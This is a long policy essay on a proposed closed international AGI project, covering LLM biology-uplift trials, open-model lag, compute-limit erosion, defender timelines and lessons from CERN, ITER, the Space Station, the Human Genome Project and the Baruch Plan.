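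How much AI helps has been hard to establish, and the best experiment found a smaller effect than many people expected. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, most of them undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the best models that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered in mid-2025, with the safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

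The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2 percent), against five of the 76 without (6.6 percent), so Hong and colleagues found no significant benefit from AI. Both groups said YouTube was more helpful than any single AI model.

But because so few participants finished, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69 percent of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of those without it. Pooling all the tasks after the fact, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range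 from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a different result for problems on a screen, where access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The headline figure of 4.16 seems to be an odds ratio, since accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.5. The two results are consistent if mid-2025 models had a good deal of biological knowledge but could not teach people hands-on skills, or if novices could not tell good advice from bad.

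The evidence that wide access is dangerous is therefore much better for hacking, where a model can do the whole job itself, than for biology. But the trial used models that are now well over a year old, and AGI would by definition be as good as an expert at working out why an experiment had failed. The biological case for a closed phase is a forecast about much stronger systems, which the trial neither confirms nor refutes.

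### How far open models trail closed ones

Holding back a model limits access to its capabilities only until another developer releases one as good. Fasano and colleagues consider GLM-5.3, which came out about five months after Claude Mythos Preview, comparable to it at building attacks. Blanco reports that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Some commentators had already given up on restriction. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that it was no longer possible to keep such capabilities from people with bad intentions.

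*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent overall measurement, dated 3 December. It measures how far an open model lags by counting from the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score on a general index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

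Other measurements give somewhat longer lags. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an earlier Z.ai model in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), and Mozilla compared the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from Epoch AI, estimates the lag for hacking. The British institute, AISI, has also estimated it, most recently in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

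| Measured by | Open model | Compared on | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| Mozilla | Open models generally | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall capability | About 6 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
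| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking | About 5 months |

AISI found a gap of 6 to 10 months for hacking through most of 2025. The gap narrowed in the first half of 2026 and has stayed about the same since.

These figures measure the lag from a closed model's public release. Companies finish models before they release them, so the lag behind the strongest existing systems is longer.

The lag of three to seven months arose under restricted access, while outsiders were still free to develop their own models. It would be longer in a closed phase, but nobody has measured how much longer. Open developers now buy chips in large numbers, read published research, hire from their rivals and can train on the answers that closed models give. They would lose most of these advantages if a treaty stopped all development beyond a set limit and the project kept its models and methods to itself. But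 outsiders would start close behind, so the limit would have to take effect before they reached the dangerous capability themselves.

### How a restriction wears out

A limit on training compute loses force as developers learn to do more with less. Suppose a dangerous system takes *T* FLOP to train today, and training efficiency improves *g*-fold a year. After *t* years the same system takes

*T* / *g*<sup>*t*</sup> FLOP.

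With *T* = 10<sup>27</sup> and *g* = 3, the requirement falls 27-fold in three years, to about 3.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A developer would at first need about 290,000 chips like those in the earlier FLOP example, running for 100 days. Three years later it would need about 11,000, or about 3,900 if chips also became 1.4 times as fast each year.

The value of *g* is uncertain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by researchers from Epoch AI and elsewhere, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which makes *g* about 2.83. Its plausible range of five to 14 months puts *g* between 1.81 and 5.3. AI did little of the research in those years and does much more now, so *g* may be higher today. The table below therefore includes a *g* of 10 as a hypothetical fast case. The last column assumes that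 outsiders can gather 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP unnoticed, and gives the time until that is enough.

| Efficiency gain a year, *g* | FLOP needed after three years | Years until 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.81 | 1.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 7.8 |
| 2.83 | 4.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 4.4 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 4.2 |
| 5.3 | 6.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2.0 |

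So a fixed limit would probably delay the danger by years, but not decades. Governments could lower the limit as efficiency improves, but they would then have to inspect more and smaller computing sites. Keeping the project's methods secret might also slow *g*. But anyone could use already downloaded models to search for better training methods.

People sometimes cite a larger number, Epoch AI's estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. This is the price of getting answers from an existing model, and it also reflects cheaper chips, smaller models and price competition. Using 13 for *g* would put the requirement after three years at about 4.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, about 80 times too low if the true value is 3. The price figure does suggest how quickly misuse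 becomes affordable once a capable model is available.

### Whether defenders can finish in time

How much a delay helps depends on how long defenders need to prepare. Suppose they need to work with a new capability for 12 months before they can cope with attackers who have it, but everyone gets access after five. Attackers then have the advantage for seven months. Keeping access closed for another seven months would remove that advantage, and a shorter extension would remove part of it.

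A few months is enough time to find many flaws in software. Organisations with early access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable models became freely available, according to Fasano and colleagues. In a British government trial described in *When AI leaves the lab*, staff at nine public bodies used AI to examine their own code for a month. They recorded 407 findings, spent £13,000 on AI usage, and fixed all the critical weaknesses.

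Getting fixes to the people who need them takes longer. The Firefox experiment worked because attackers could read a fix before users received it, and Ament and colleagues warn that even weekly updates may be too slow. Many of the attacks the NCSC described involved organisations that had neglected basic precautions for years, and another six months' notice might not have changed their habits. Martin, who reported the agency's account of the attacks, also reported that David Chismon, a senior technologist there, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because automated defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on.

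Biological defences take even longer to put in place. Software makers can release a fix in a day, but vaccines, protective equipment and cleaner indoor air require factories, trials and building work. A closed phase long enough to fix software could easily be too short to prepare biological defences.

The 12 months in the example also start on the day defenders can use the new capability. If the joint project gave nobody access to AGI, the 12 months would not begin, and hospitals and power companies could end the closed phase no better prepared than they were at the start. Anthropic's restriction was useful because it gave defenders access first. A joint project would need to do the same, but each additional user makes a leak more likely.

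### The case for resilience instead of restriction

Critics of restriction usually accept that misuse is a danger, but think that keeping the technology scarce is the wrong way to deal with it. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that dangerous capabilities will spread and that governments should prepare for this. She proposes that society use the "adaptation buffer", the time between the first demonstration of an AI capability and its wide availability, to become more resilient. She considers this more realistic and less authoritarian than non-proliferation.

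As dangerous systems come to need fewer chips, a government determined to maintain the restriction would have to intrude further every year. Inspectors can watch a small number of enormous buildings while such a system needs hundreds of thousands of chips, but they would have to watch universities and ordinary businesses once it needs only a few hundred. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* compares this with nuclear non-proliferation, which has taken decades of diplomacy, a permanent inspectorate and even military confrontation. That effort was at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb requires enriched uranium.

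Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, 2024) add that restriction becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, November 2026) call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of AI's effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. This is more reassuring about the economy than about crime, because a hospital may take years to adopt a new tool, while a gang has no formal purchasing process to slow it down. The autumn's attackers seem to have adopted their tools within weeks.

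Supporters of a closed phase can reply that they want resilience too, and that a temporary restriction gives people time to build it. Toner's buffer is itself a delay, though an unplanned one that arises because new capabilities are expensive at first. The remaining disagreement is over whether governments should deliberately lengthen it. If five months aren't enough and two years would be, her reasoning gives some support to trying for the longer delay, provided enforcement doesn't require the intrusive powers she objects to. The arithmetic suggests that enforcement might not require them at first, while the necessary computing is still concentrated in a few places.

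This reply fails if nobody builds the defences. A restriction can make that more likely, because governments and companies tend to spend money on threats they can see, and a successful restriction keeps the threat out of sight. Gradual release makes defences more likely, because people meet each new capability while it is still fairly weak and learn from the harm it does what to repair. A society shut out for three years would have to deal with all the change at once.

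It also fails if someone steals the weights, since governments would then be planning around a delay that had already ended. And it fails for any capability that has no good defence. If attackers with AGI could always design a disease faster than others could respond to it, a two-year delay would postpone the disaster by two years, and only a permanent restriction would prevent it. That is a different proposal from the one Hassabis described, and people who had agreed to wait for access could fairly object to it.

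## What CERN, ITER and other joint science projects show

People who think governments could build AGI together usually cite CERN as a precedent, and sometimes ITER, the International Space Station and the Human Genome Project. In each case several countries funded one goal for many years, which is evidence that large joint projects are possible. But a joint AGI project would also have to keep its results secret for a time and stop everyone else from doing the same work, and none of these four projects forbade outsiders to compete.

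### CERN

Twelve European states founded CERN less than ten years after the Second World War. They agreed on a provisional council in February 1952 and opened the final treaty for signature in July 1953. The treaty entered into force in September 1954. By 2025 CERN had 25 members and an annual budget of well over a billion Swiss francs.

Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), contributions depend on each member's average national income over three years, and the council may cap any one member's share. Each member has one vote regardless of what it pays, so Germany, which pays about a fifth of the budget, has as many votes as Estonia. Most decisions need a simple majority, but appointing a director-general needs two thirds of all members and admitting a new state needs all of them. A country that joins later must help pay for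 equipment the others have already bought. A member that falls about two years behind with its payments loses its vote, unless the council excuses it.

Article II of the CERN Convention says that the organization "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and that its experimental and theoretical results shall be "published or otherwise made generally available". FCDO (1960), the British foreign ministry's copy of the original treaty, has the same wording, so both rules date from CERN's founding.

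CERN has been open from its first day, while an AGI project with a closed phase would start in secret and open later, so it could not copy CERN's publication rule at first. Because CERN publishes its findings, other countries don't need inspectors to reassure them that it isn't building weapons. A secret laboratory with the same peaceful mission would have to earn that trust some other way.

Article III of the Convention also lets members withhold information from one another if they consider that sharing it would harm their security. This rarely matters in particle physics, but in an AGI project a member could use such a clause to hold back its best training methods, or what its intelligence agencies know about a secret data centre.

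CERN's best-known machine, the Large Hadron Collider, was late and over budget, but it worked. In the mid-1990s CERN's council set aside 2.6 billion Swiss francs for the accelerator. A review in 2001 found it would cost about 480 million more, and the start slipped from 2005 to 2008. Nine days after the first beams circulated, a faulty electrical connection damaged a row of magnets, and repairs took more than a year. In 2012 physicists used the collider to discover the Higgs boson, the main thing they had built it to look for.

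### ITER

The leaders of the two Cold War superpowers, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, called for international work on fusion energy at their Geneva summit in November 1985, and Physics World dates ITER's conception to that year. The members did not sign the founding agreement until 2006. Before then, the United States left the project and rejoined it, and Europe and Japan argued for years over which of them would host the reactor.

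ITER's seven members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. According to ITER (2026), Europe, as host, pays almost half of the construction cost and the other six split the rest equally, which works out at roughly 9 percent each. They pay mostly in kind, by delivering finished parts. This gives each member's companies practice in building fusion machinery, but *ITER's new project baseline*, from the Polish institute IFPiLM, notes that it also makes the total cost hard to state. The ITER Council must agree unanimously on its most important decisions, such as choosing a director-general. Members may use knowledge from the project in their own public fusion research without paying royalties, and the agreement allows only peaceful uses.

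ITER has performed badly against its plans. When the members signed, they expected a first plasma (the hot gas in which fusion happens) in 2016. A later plan moved this to 2025. According to Nuclear Engineering International, engineers then found defects in major components, and in 2024 the management dropped the 2025 test, which would have meant running the machine with those defects unrepaired. *The ITER Project* (Barabaschi, 2024), a set of slides by the director-general, compares the last two plans. The end dates in the table come from the European Court of Auditors.

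| Milestone | 2016 plan | 2024 plan |
|---|---|---|
| First operation | 2025, a brief low-energy test | 2034, 27 months of research |
| Full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 |
| Operation with deuterium and tritium, the real fusion fuel | 2035 | 2039 |
| End of project | 2042 | 2059 |

The first row makes the latest delay look worse than it is, because the machine that starts in 2034 (2035 according to the auditors) should be much more complete than the one planned for 2025. The latest delay pushes back the most important experiments by four years, on top of earlier delays.

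Barabaschi put the extra cost of the new plan at €5 billion, according to Science|Business' *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun*. The auditors report that the EU's estimate of its own total cost rose from €21.2 billion at the end of 2023 to €25.8 billion a year later. That is an increase of about 19 percent after inflation, and most of it came from the new plan. Agence Europe's *ITER nuclear fusion project could suffer further delays and cost overruns* describes an earlier overrun, when an audit found that the EU's share of construction had reached €12 billion in 2008 prices, €5.4 billion more than governments had approved in 2010.

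Work has gone better since. ITER (2025) reported that the project was somewhat ahead of the new schedule and spending less than planned. In July 2026 engineers installed the sixth of the reactor's nine main sections almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). However, managers had recently rewritten the plan, which made it easier to keep to.

The members' legal commitments do not yet match the new dates. The ITER agreement runs to 2042, and the council can extend it by ten years, still seven years short of 2059. The auditors warn that members might refuse to sign an extension. A French decree also requires the reactor to be running before April 2037 unless France allows more time. In June 2024 the council took note of the new plan and let staff work from it, but did not formally approve it. In November it backed the "overall approach" (ITER, 2024). A fusion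 project can continue for a while under a plan its members have not fully adopted, but a council deciding whether to train a more powerful AI system would need to give a clear yes or no.

### The International Space Station

In 1984 Reagan told NASA to build a space station within a decade, and the agency expected it to cost about $8 billion. Canada, Japan and several European countries joined the plan in 1988. Russia joined after the Soviet Union collapsed, and 15 governments signed the present agreement in January 1998. Crews have lived on the International Space Station since 2000, and the partners finished most of the assembly in 2011. The European Space Agency has put the total cost at around €100 billion over decades.

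The partners in the International Space Station avoided a common budget where they could. They settle many shared costs by barter, for instance by flying cargo. Each partner owns the modules it supplies and applies its own law inside them, so for patent purposes an invention made in the Japanese laboratory was made in Japan. Outside the Russian part, each agency gets a fixed share of resources such as power and crew time: 76.6 percent for NASA, 12.8 for Japan, 8.3 for Europe and 2.3 for Canada. Committees seek consensus, and NASA can usually decide if they don't reach it.

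The International Space Station agreement reserves the station for peaceful purposes, but each partner decides whether a proposed use of its own modules is peaceful. This is a much weaker promise than CERN's. Countries with military space programmes probably would not have signed without this freedom, and governments would want something similar in an AGI project.

Countries can own separate parts of the International Space Station because it is built from modules. In a joint AGI project, each country could own some of the chips or a data centre, but the trained model couldn't be divided up in the same way. The members would have to decide together who may use the finished system, a problem the station's designers largely avoided.

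### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project had no treaty. Two American agencies, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy, agreed to work together in 1988 and started the project in 1990, planning to spend $3 billion over 15 years. It grew into a consortium of 20 centres in the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and China. Each funder paid for its own centres, and the scientists who ran them divided up the genome at meetings without a formal voting system. A British charity, the Wellcome Trust, paid for the centre that sequenced about a third of the genome.

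At a 1996 meeting in Bermuda, the leading centres agreed to put new DNA sequences online, preferably within 24 hours, and to leave the whole genome in the public domain. The Bermuda Principles were stricter than CERN's publication rule because they gave the centres almost no time to exploit their data before everyone else saw it.

Two years later the biologist Craig Venter started a company, Celera, and announced that it would sequence the genome in three years for about a tenth of the public budget. Celera planned to sell access to its database, and it could download the consortium's data as they appeared while keeping its own private. The consortium responded by promising to release a rough draft earlier and fill the gaps later. The two sides announced their drafts together at the White House in June 2000. In April 2003 the consortium declared the work complete, two years early and under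 budget at $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, although about 8 percent of the genome was not sequenced until 2022.

The Human Genome Project was the only one of the four to beat its schedule, partly because it risked losing to a private company. This is awkward for supporters of a joint AGI project, because they want to remove that pressure. The consortium reacted to its rival much as the racing models predict, by releasing a less finished result sooner. The gaps in the genome did no harm and scientists could fill them later, but if an AGI project skipped a safety test, it might be impossible to make up for it afterward.

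Celera also provides some of the best evidence on the effects of a temporary restriction. The company limited the use of genes it had sequenced first, but only until the consortium sequenced them too, which took two years at most. The economist Heidi Williams later compared these genes with ones that had always been public. She estimated that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 percent, and the shortfall persisted after the restrictions ended. The figure doesn't transfer to AGI, but it is a reason not to assume that a closed phase would do no harm after it ended.

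### Five differences from an AGI project

| | CERN | ITER | Space Station | Human Genome Project | AGI project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cost more than any one member could pay? | More than most could | More than most would | Not for the United States | Not for the United States | Not for the United States or China |
| Commercial value | Low | High, but decades away | Low | High for some genes | Very high, and soon |
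| Military value | Low | Low | Some, mainly in the rockets | Low | Very high |
| Secrecy | Must publish results | Members share results | Partners protect their own technology | Data online within a day | Weights and methods secret |
| Could rivals do the work alone? | Yes, at great expense | Several are trying | China did | Celera largely did | Several companies are trying |

Sharing costs is the simplest reason for governments to work together, and it can persuade a country that had planned to build alone. The United States was building a collider larger than CERN's until Congress cancelled it in 1993, with about $2 billion already spent. American physicists then turned to CERN, and their government paid for part of its new collider. Cost does not give the countries that most need to stop racing to AGI the same reason to share, because they can afford to pay for their own projects. Smaller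 countries would gain a lot from pooling their money, since they cannot afford to spend what the leading companies do. The European blueprint from CFG mentions that Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025 alone, roughly three times what the EU expects to pay for its whole part in ITER.

Commercial value matters because it attracts competitors from outside the project. For most of CERN's history, nobody could make money from finding a particle first. CERN did invent the World Wide Web, which proved enormously valuable, and gave the software away in 1993. Fusion research used to look similarly unprofitable, but private companies are now building their own reactors, and the auditors list competition from fusion projects outside the EU as a threat to ITER's relevance. Faster rivals could make ITER irrelevant before it runs, and could do the same to an AGI project that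 took ten years to set up.

Governments tend to keep research secret when it has military value, and they let CERN publish everything because they saw little military use in what it would find. They already treat frontier models differently, as the American export controls of June 2026 showed. An AGI project would be closer to a weapons laboratory than to CERN in its military value and secrecy, even if everyone working there had peaceful aims such as curing diseases.

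### Whether these projects show that rivals can cooperate

CERN brought together countries that had recently been at war, including France and West Germany, but by then most of its members were on the same side in the Cold War. The Soviet Union never joined. In 1956 it and its allies founded their own institute at Dubna, near Moscow, which also declares that its results may serve only peaceful purposes, according to *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025). Physicists from the two sides visited each other, and from 1967 CERN scientists worked at a new Soviet accelerator, then the most powerful in the world, in return for equipment CERN supplied. The rivals cooperated, but each side kept its own laboratory. The closest equivalent in AI would be American and Chinese laboratories exchanging safety researchers, which would not require a joint project.

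ITER's origin is better evidence, since Reagan and Gorbachev led rival powers when they endorsed it. But their joint statement about fusion committed them to very little, and the members signed the ITER agreement 15 years after the Soviet Union collapsed. Russia likewise joined the space station after losing the Cold War, when the United States wanted to keep Russian rocket engineers from selling their skills to other countries.

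The United States and the Soviet Union did not work together on reaching the Moon while they were racing to get there. John F. Kennedy proposed a joint expedition in September 1963, but Moscow did not take up the offer, Congress moved to block money for it, and the race went on. This case resembles AGI more closely than CERN does, although one failed proposal can't prove that such offers always fail.

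China's absence from the International Space Station is a worse sign for an international AGI project. The United States never let it in, and in 2011 Congress barred NASA from working directly with China without special permission. China built its own station, Tiangong, and finished it in 2022. A similar split over AGI would be more serious because two rival projects, unlike two space stations, would make each other more dangerous.

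The record of cooperation is more impressive once a project has begun. CERN suspended Russia's observer status after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and let its agreements with Russia expire in November 2024, although it kept working with the institute at Dubna. ITER has continued to work with Russia. The EU has cut many other scientific ties with Russia but still works with it on fusion, according to Andersen's *Därför fortsätter samarbetet mellan ryska och europeiska forskare* (2026) and Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026). In June 2026, *FYI Fusion* (2026), a newsletter from India's Institute for Plasma Research, noted that ITER had installed its first Russian gyrotrons, which heat the plasma. Russians are also due to take several management posts at ITER, according to the Russian agency ПРАЙМ's *Россия займет ряд мест в управленческой структуре международного реактора ИТЭР*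 (2026). Americans and Russians have also continued to live and work together on the space station throughout the war.

The most likely explanation is that some projects depended on Russia more than others. CERN could manage without it. ITER relied so heavily on Russian parts that auditors called Russia's involvement a risk to the schedule. Managers replied that Russia was keeping its commitments and had just shipped a giant magnet from St Petersburg (Science|Business reported both the warning and the reply). The space station uses Russian engines to stay in orbit and American solar panels for much of its power.

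An AGI project could try to create the same dependence, for example by placing essential machines in several countries. But a member that copied the model weights would no longer need its partners, and the better the system was, the more tempting it would be to leave.

### How MAGIC and the European blueprint use the comparison

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a single laboratory with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. They cite CERN and ITER as precedents for this control. They say CERN "retains exclusive access" to its facilities, and they consider ITER's reactor too costly and complex for any one nation to replicate.

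Neither CERN nor ITER is a precedent for an enforced monopoly. CERN owns the only collider of its kind because nobody else has paid for one. No treaty forbids others from building one, and an American laboratory near Chicago ran a competing collider until 2011. Thousands of visiting scientists use CERN's machine, many of them from countries that are not members. ITER's members can and do run other fusion experiments at home. The expense of a collider is enough to preserve CERN's monopoly, but others could afford large training runs, so MAGIC would need a global moratorium on them.

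CERN is also a poor model for MAGIC's security. Hausenloy and colleagues want isolated networks, lifestyle monitoring for scientists and prison for those who leak. They say in a footnote, without giving a source, that CERN staff who handle classified information need a SECRET-level clearance. Even if some do, CERN has to publish its results, which MAGIC could not do. Their other example, the Manhattan Project, fits the plan much better. They say that the United States kept the nature of the project secret until 1946, though 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. But Soviet spies on the Los Alamos staff leaked the secret to the rival that mattered most. These problems don't refute the case for MAGIC, which rests on the danger of unchecked AI development, but they do mean that the proposal is new and that CERN's success can't show whether it would work.

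CFG uses the CERN name more modestly, as proof that Europe can bring scientists together for an ambitious goal. It models the project's research structure on ARPA, the American defence research agency that funded the forerunner of the internet. ARPA's programme directors have wide freedom to start and stop projects, which suits a field that changes every few months better than CERN's long building programmes do. The blueprint also explicitly calls for more secrecy than CERN has, with strong protection for model weights and membership tiers that keep sensitive technology from newer partners.

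These changes are sensible, but they leave CFG's proposal with little in common with CERN beyond shared funding and the name. The laboratory would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years, with each year costing several times CERN's annual budget. Its first members would be European countries and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. CERN's history supports a plan for friendly countries to pool their money, but it gives much less reason to hope that the same laboratory could bring in China or persuade American companies to stop.

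### What an AGI project could borrow

The most useful parts of CERN's Convention to copy are its rules on funding and staff. Contributions based on national income, with a cap, would let poorer countries join without letting the richest one buy control. A special payment from countries that join late would make waiting to see whether the project succeeds less tempting. The Convention also forbids CERN's staff to take instructions from any government. An AGI project would need this rule even more, because many of its staff would hold security clearances from their own countries.

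The founders could adopt the Human Genome Project's practice of fixing a budget for social questions. The American agencies set aside between 3 and 5 percent of their genome funds to study the project's ethical, legal and social effects. This was a modest, tested version of the work Hassabis wants philosophers and economists to do during the final steps to AGI.

Contributions in kind could also work for an AGI project, with members supplying chips, electricity, buildings or researchers. Chips of the same type are interchangeable, so the project might avoid some of the trouble ITER has had fitting together large parts made on different continents. But members also care about what they learn from their share of the work. When ITER's new plan called for 48 more gyrotrons, the EU's fusion agency offered to make up to 16 of them in place of some of its cash payments, partly to strengthen European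 industry in that technology. In an AGI project, few members would be satisfied with supplying electricity, because every member would want to do the work from which it could learn how to train the model.

A neutral site also has some appeal. Geneva suited CERN, and Hausenloy and colleagues suggest Singapore, which is on good terms with both the United States and China. But the host country still has power over the site, just as ITER depends on French licences and decrees. A small neutral country is less likely than a great power to seize an AGI laboratory, but also less able to protect one.

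An AGI project could not let members leave as easily as CERN does. CERN's members can leave a programme by giving notice after any agreed minimum period, and Spain left CERN itself in 1969 and rejoined in 1983. Spain's departure did no damage because everything it took away was also available in journals. If a country left an AGI project, its scientists would take home everything they had learned, and possibly a copy of the model's weights. An AGI treaty would therefore have to restrict what members may do after they leave, which none of these four projects had much reason to attempt.

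## Two attempts at shared control: the Baruch Plan and Intelsat

Twice after the Second World War, the United States offered to share control of a strategic technology in which it led. In 1946 it proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority, but the talks failed within months. In 1964 it joined with allies to found Intelsat, an organisation that owned and ran communications satellites and stayed under international control until 2001. The two cases help show when a leading country will share control. Getting one to do so is probably the hardest practical problem for a joint AGI project.

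### A world monopoly on dangerous atomic work

In January 1946, five months after American atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee to plan the international control of atomic energy. Dean Acheson, his under secretary, and David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority led the work, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer drafted much of the plan. The State Department released it that spring as *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, and described it as a basis for discussion rather than a statement of policy.

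Oppenheimer and his colleagues thought that inspection alone would fail if every country could run its own uranium mines and plants. Inspectors would have to tell peaceful work from preparations for a bomb while the countries competed with each other. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* identifies this "element of rivalry" as the reason inspection would not be enough, and proposes that only an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations be allowed to do the dangerous work. An inspector who found a secret uranium mine would then not have to work out its purpose, because any uranium mine not run by the Authority would break the rules.

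The Authority would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, run the plants that made bomb material, and do all research on atomic explosives. According to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, countries could keep other research and the safer kinds of power reactor, under the Authority's licences and inspections. This arrangement is a much better precedent than CERN for the exclusivity an AGI project would need, because the Authority would have had a legal monopoly on dangerous work. But the monopoly had no planned end, so it offers no guidance on how to finish a closed phase.

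The plan would have spread the Authority's reactors and plants over several countries in a "strategic balance", so that nobody would gain a decisive advantage if the system collapsed and governments seized whatever stood on their soil. Spreading an AGI project's data centres across countries would give less protection, because members could copy the model weights.

They also relied on a technical solution that did not work. The Authority was to distribute "denatured" fuel, which reactors could burn but which supposedly could not easily be used in a bomb. Other scientists correctly criticised the idea soon after the report came out (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021). Safe and dangerous uses are even harder to separate in AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out in the Perry World House collection that nuclear technology has visible infrastructure and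 a narrow range of uses, whereas military and civilian AI often work in exactly the same way.

### What Baruch changed

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress and conservatives liked, to present an American plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report, so he rewrote parts of it. On 14 June 1946 he told the commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005).

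Baruch left more of the mining and refining to private companies, but his most important changes concerned punishment. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that the Acheson-Lilienthal version depended on openness and cooperation rather than immediate penalties. Baruch wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly including atomic attack. He also wanted to abolish the veto on atomic matters, so that none of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council could block the punishment of a violator.

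The argument came to centre on the veto, although it hardly mattered in practice. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the other signatories could do whatever they thought necessary, including going to war, without the council's permission. Acheson agreed that the veto was irrelevant. But the Soviet Union cared about the veto because the United States and its allies could outvote it in the UN. Baruch had told the American public that abolishing the veto was vital, which made it hard for him to give way.

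### The order of steps

The Soviet Union's most serious objection was to the order in which the two sides would make concessions. Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet resources but required the United States to reveal nothing comparable. American bombs would come under international control only at the end, and until then the United States could go on making more. If the United States stopped halfway, it would keep its bombs and know where the Soviet uranium was, which Zaidi and Dafoe call a hidden American veto.

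Wallace made the same complaint from inside Truman's cabinet. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium. The plan, he objected, would require the Soviets to disclose both before the United States decided whether to continue negotiating.

A little algebra shows why the order matters so much. Suppose a country gains *G* if the whole process succeeds and loses *L* if it makes its concession and the other side then stops. If it thinks the chance of success is *p*, it should join only if

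*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, which simplifies to *p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*).

If a country gains 10 when the other side finishes and loses 30 when it doesn't, it has to be more than 75 percent sure that the other side will finish before it goes ahead. The Soviet Union had good reason to think its loss would be large, since American bombers could use a survey to find targets, and some American generals favoured a preventive attack.

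Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a plan that instead put disarmament first. Governments would ban atomic weapons at once and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would stay. Under this plan, the United States would bear the early loss, because it would have to destroy its bombs and then trust Soviet courts to punish Soviet violations. Historians think Moscow did not expect Washington to accept.

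The usual solution is to break the exchange into small matching steps. If the two sides divided their concessions into ten equal parts, the country in the example would risk losing 3 at each step instead of 30, and would need only about a 23 percent chance of success. But the concessions in 1946 were hard to divide this way. The United States had about seven bombs that January, and destroying six would have left its monopoly intact. A partial survey of the Soviet Union might also have been enough to choose targets.

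In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Diplomats understood the abstentions as a veto, since atomic control without the Soviet Union would have been pointless. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. American and Soviet stockpiles grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

### Why the talks failed

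The evidence of bad faith is strong on both sides. By August 1945 Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. By mid-1946 the Truman administration was negotiating mainly for propaganda, and Baruch's team preferred no deal to one that required a real concession. *The Baruch Plan*, a 1970s study by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, counts the plan as an early, serious attempt at shared control. That is fair to Oppenheimer and his colleagues, who believed in what they wrote, but too generous to the officials who took over from them.

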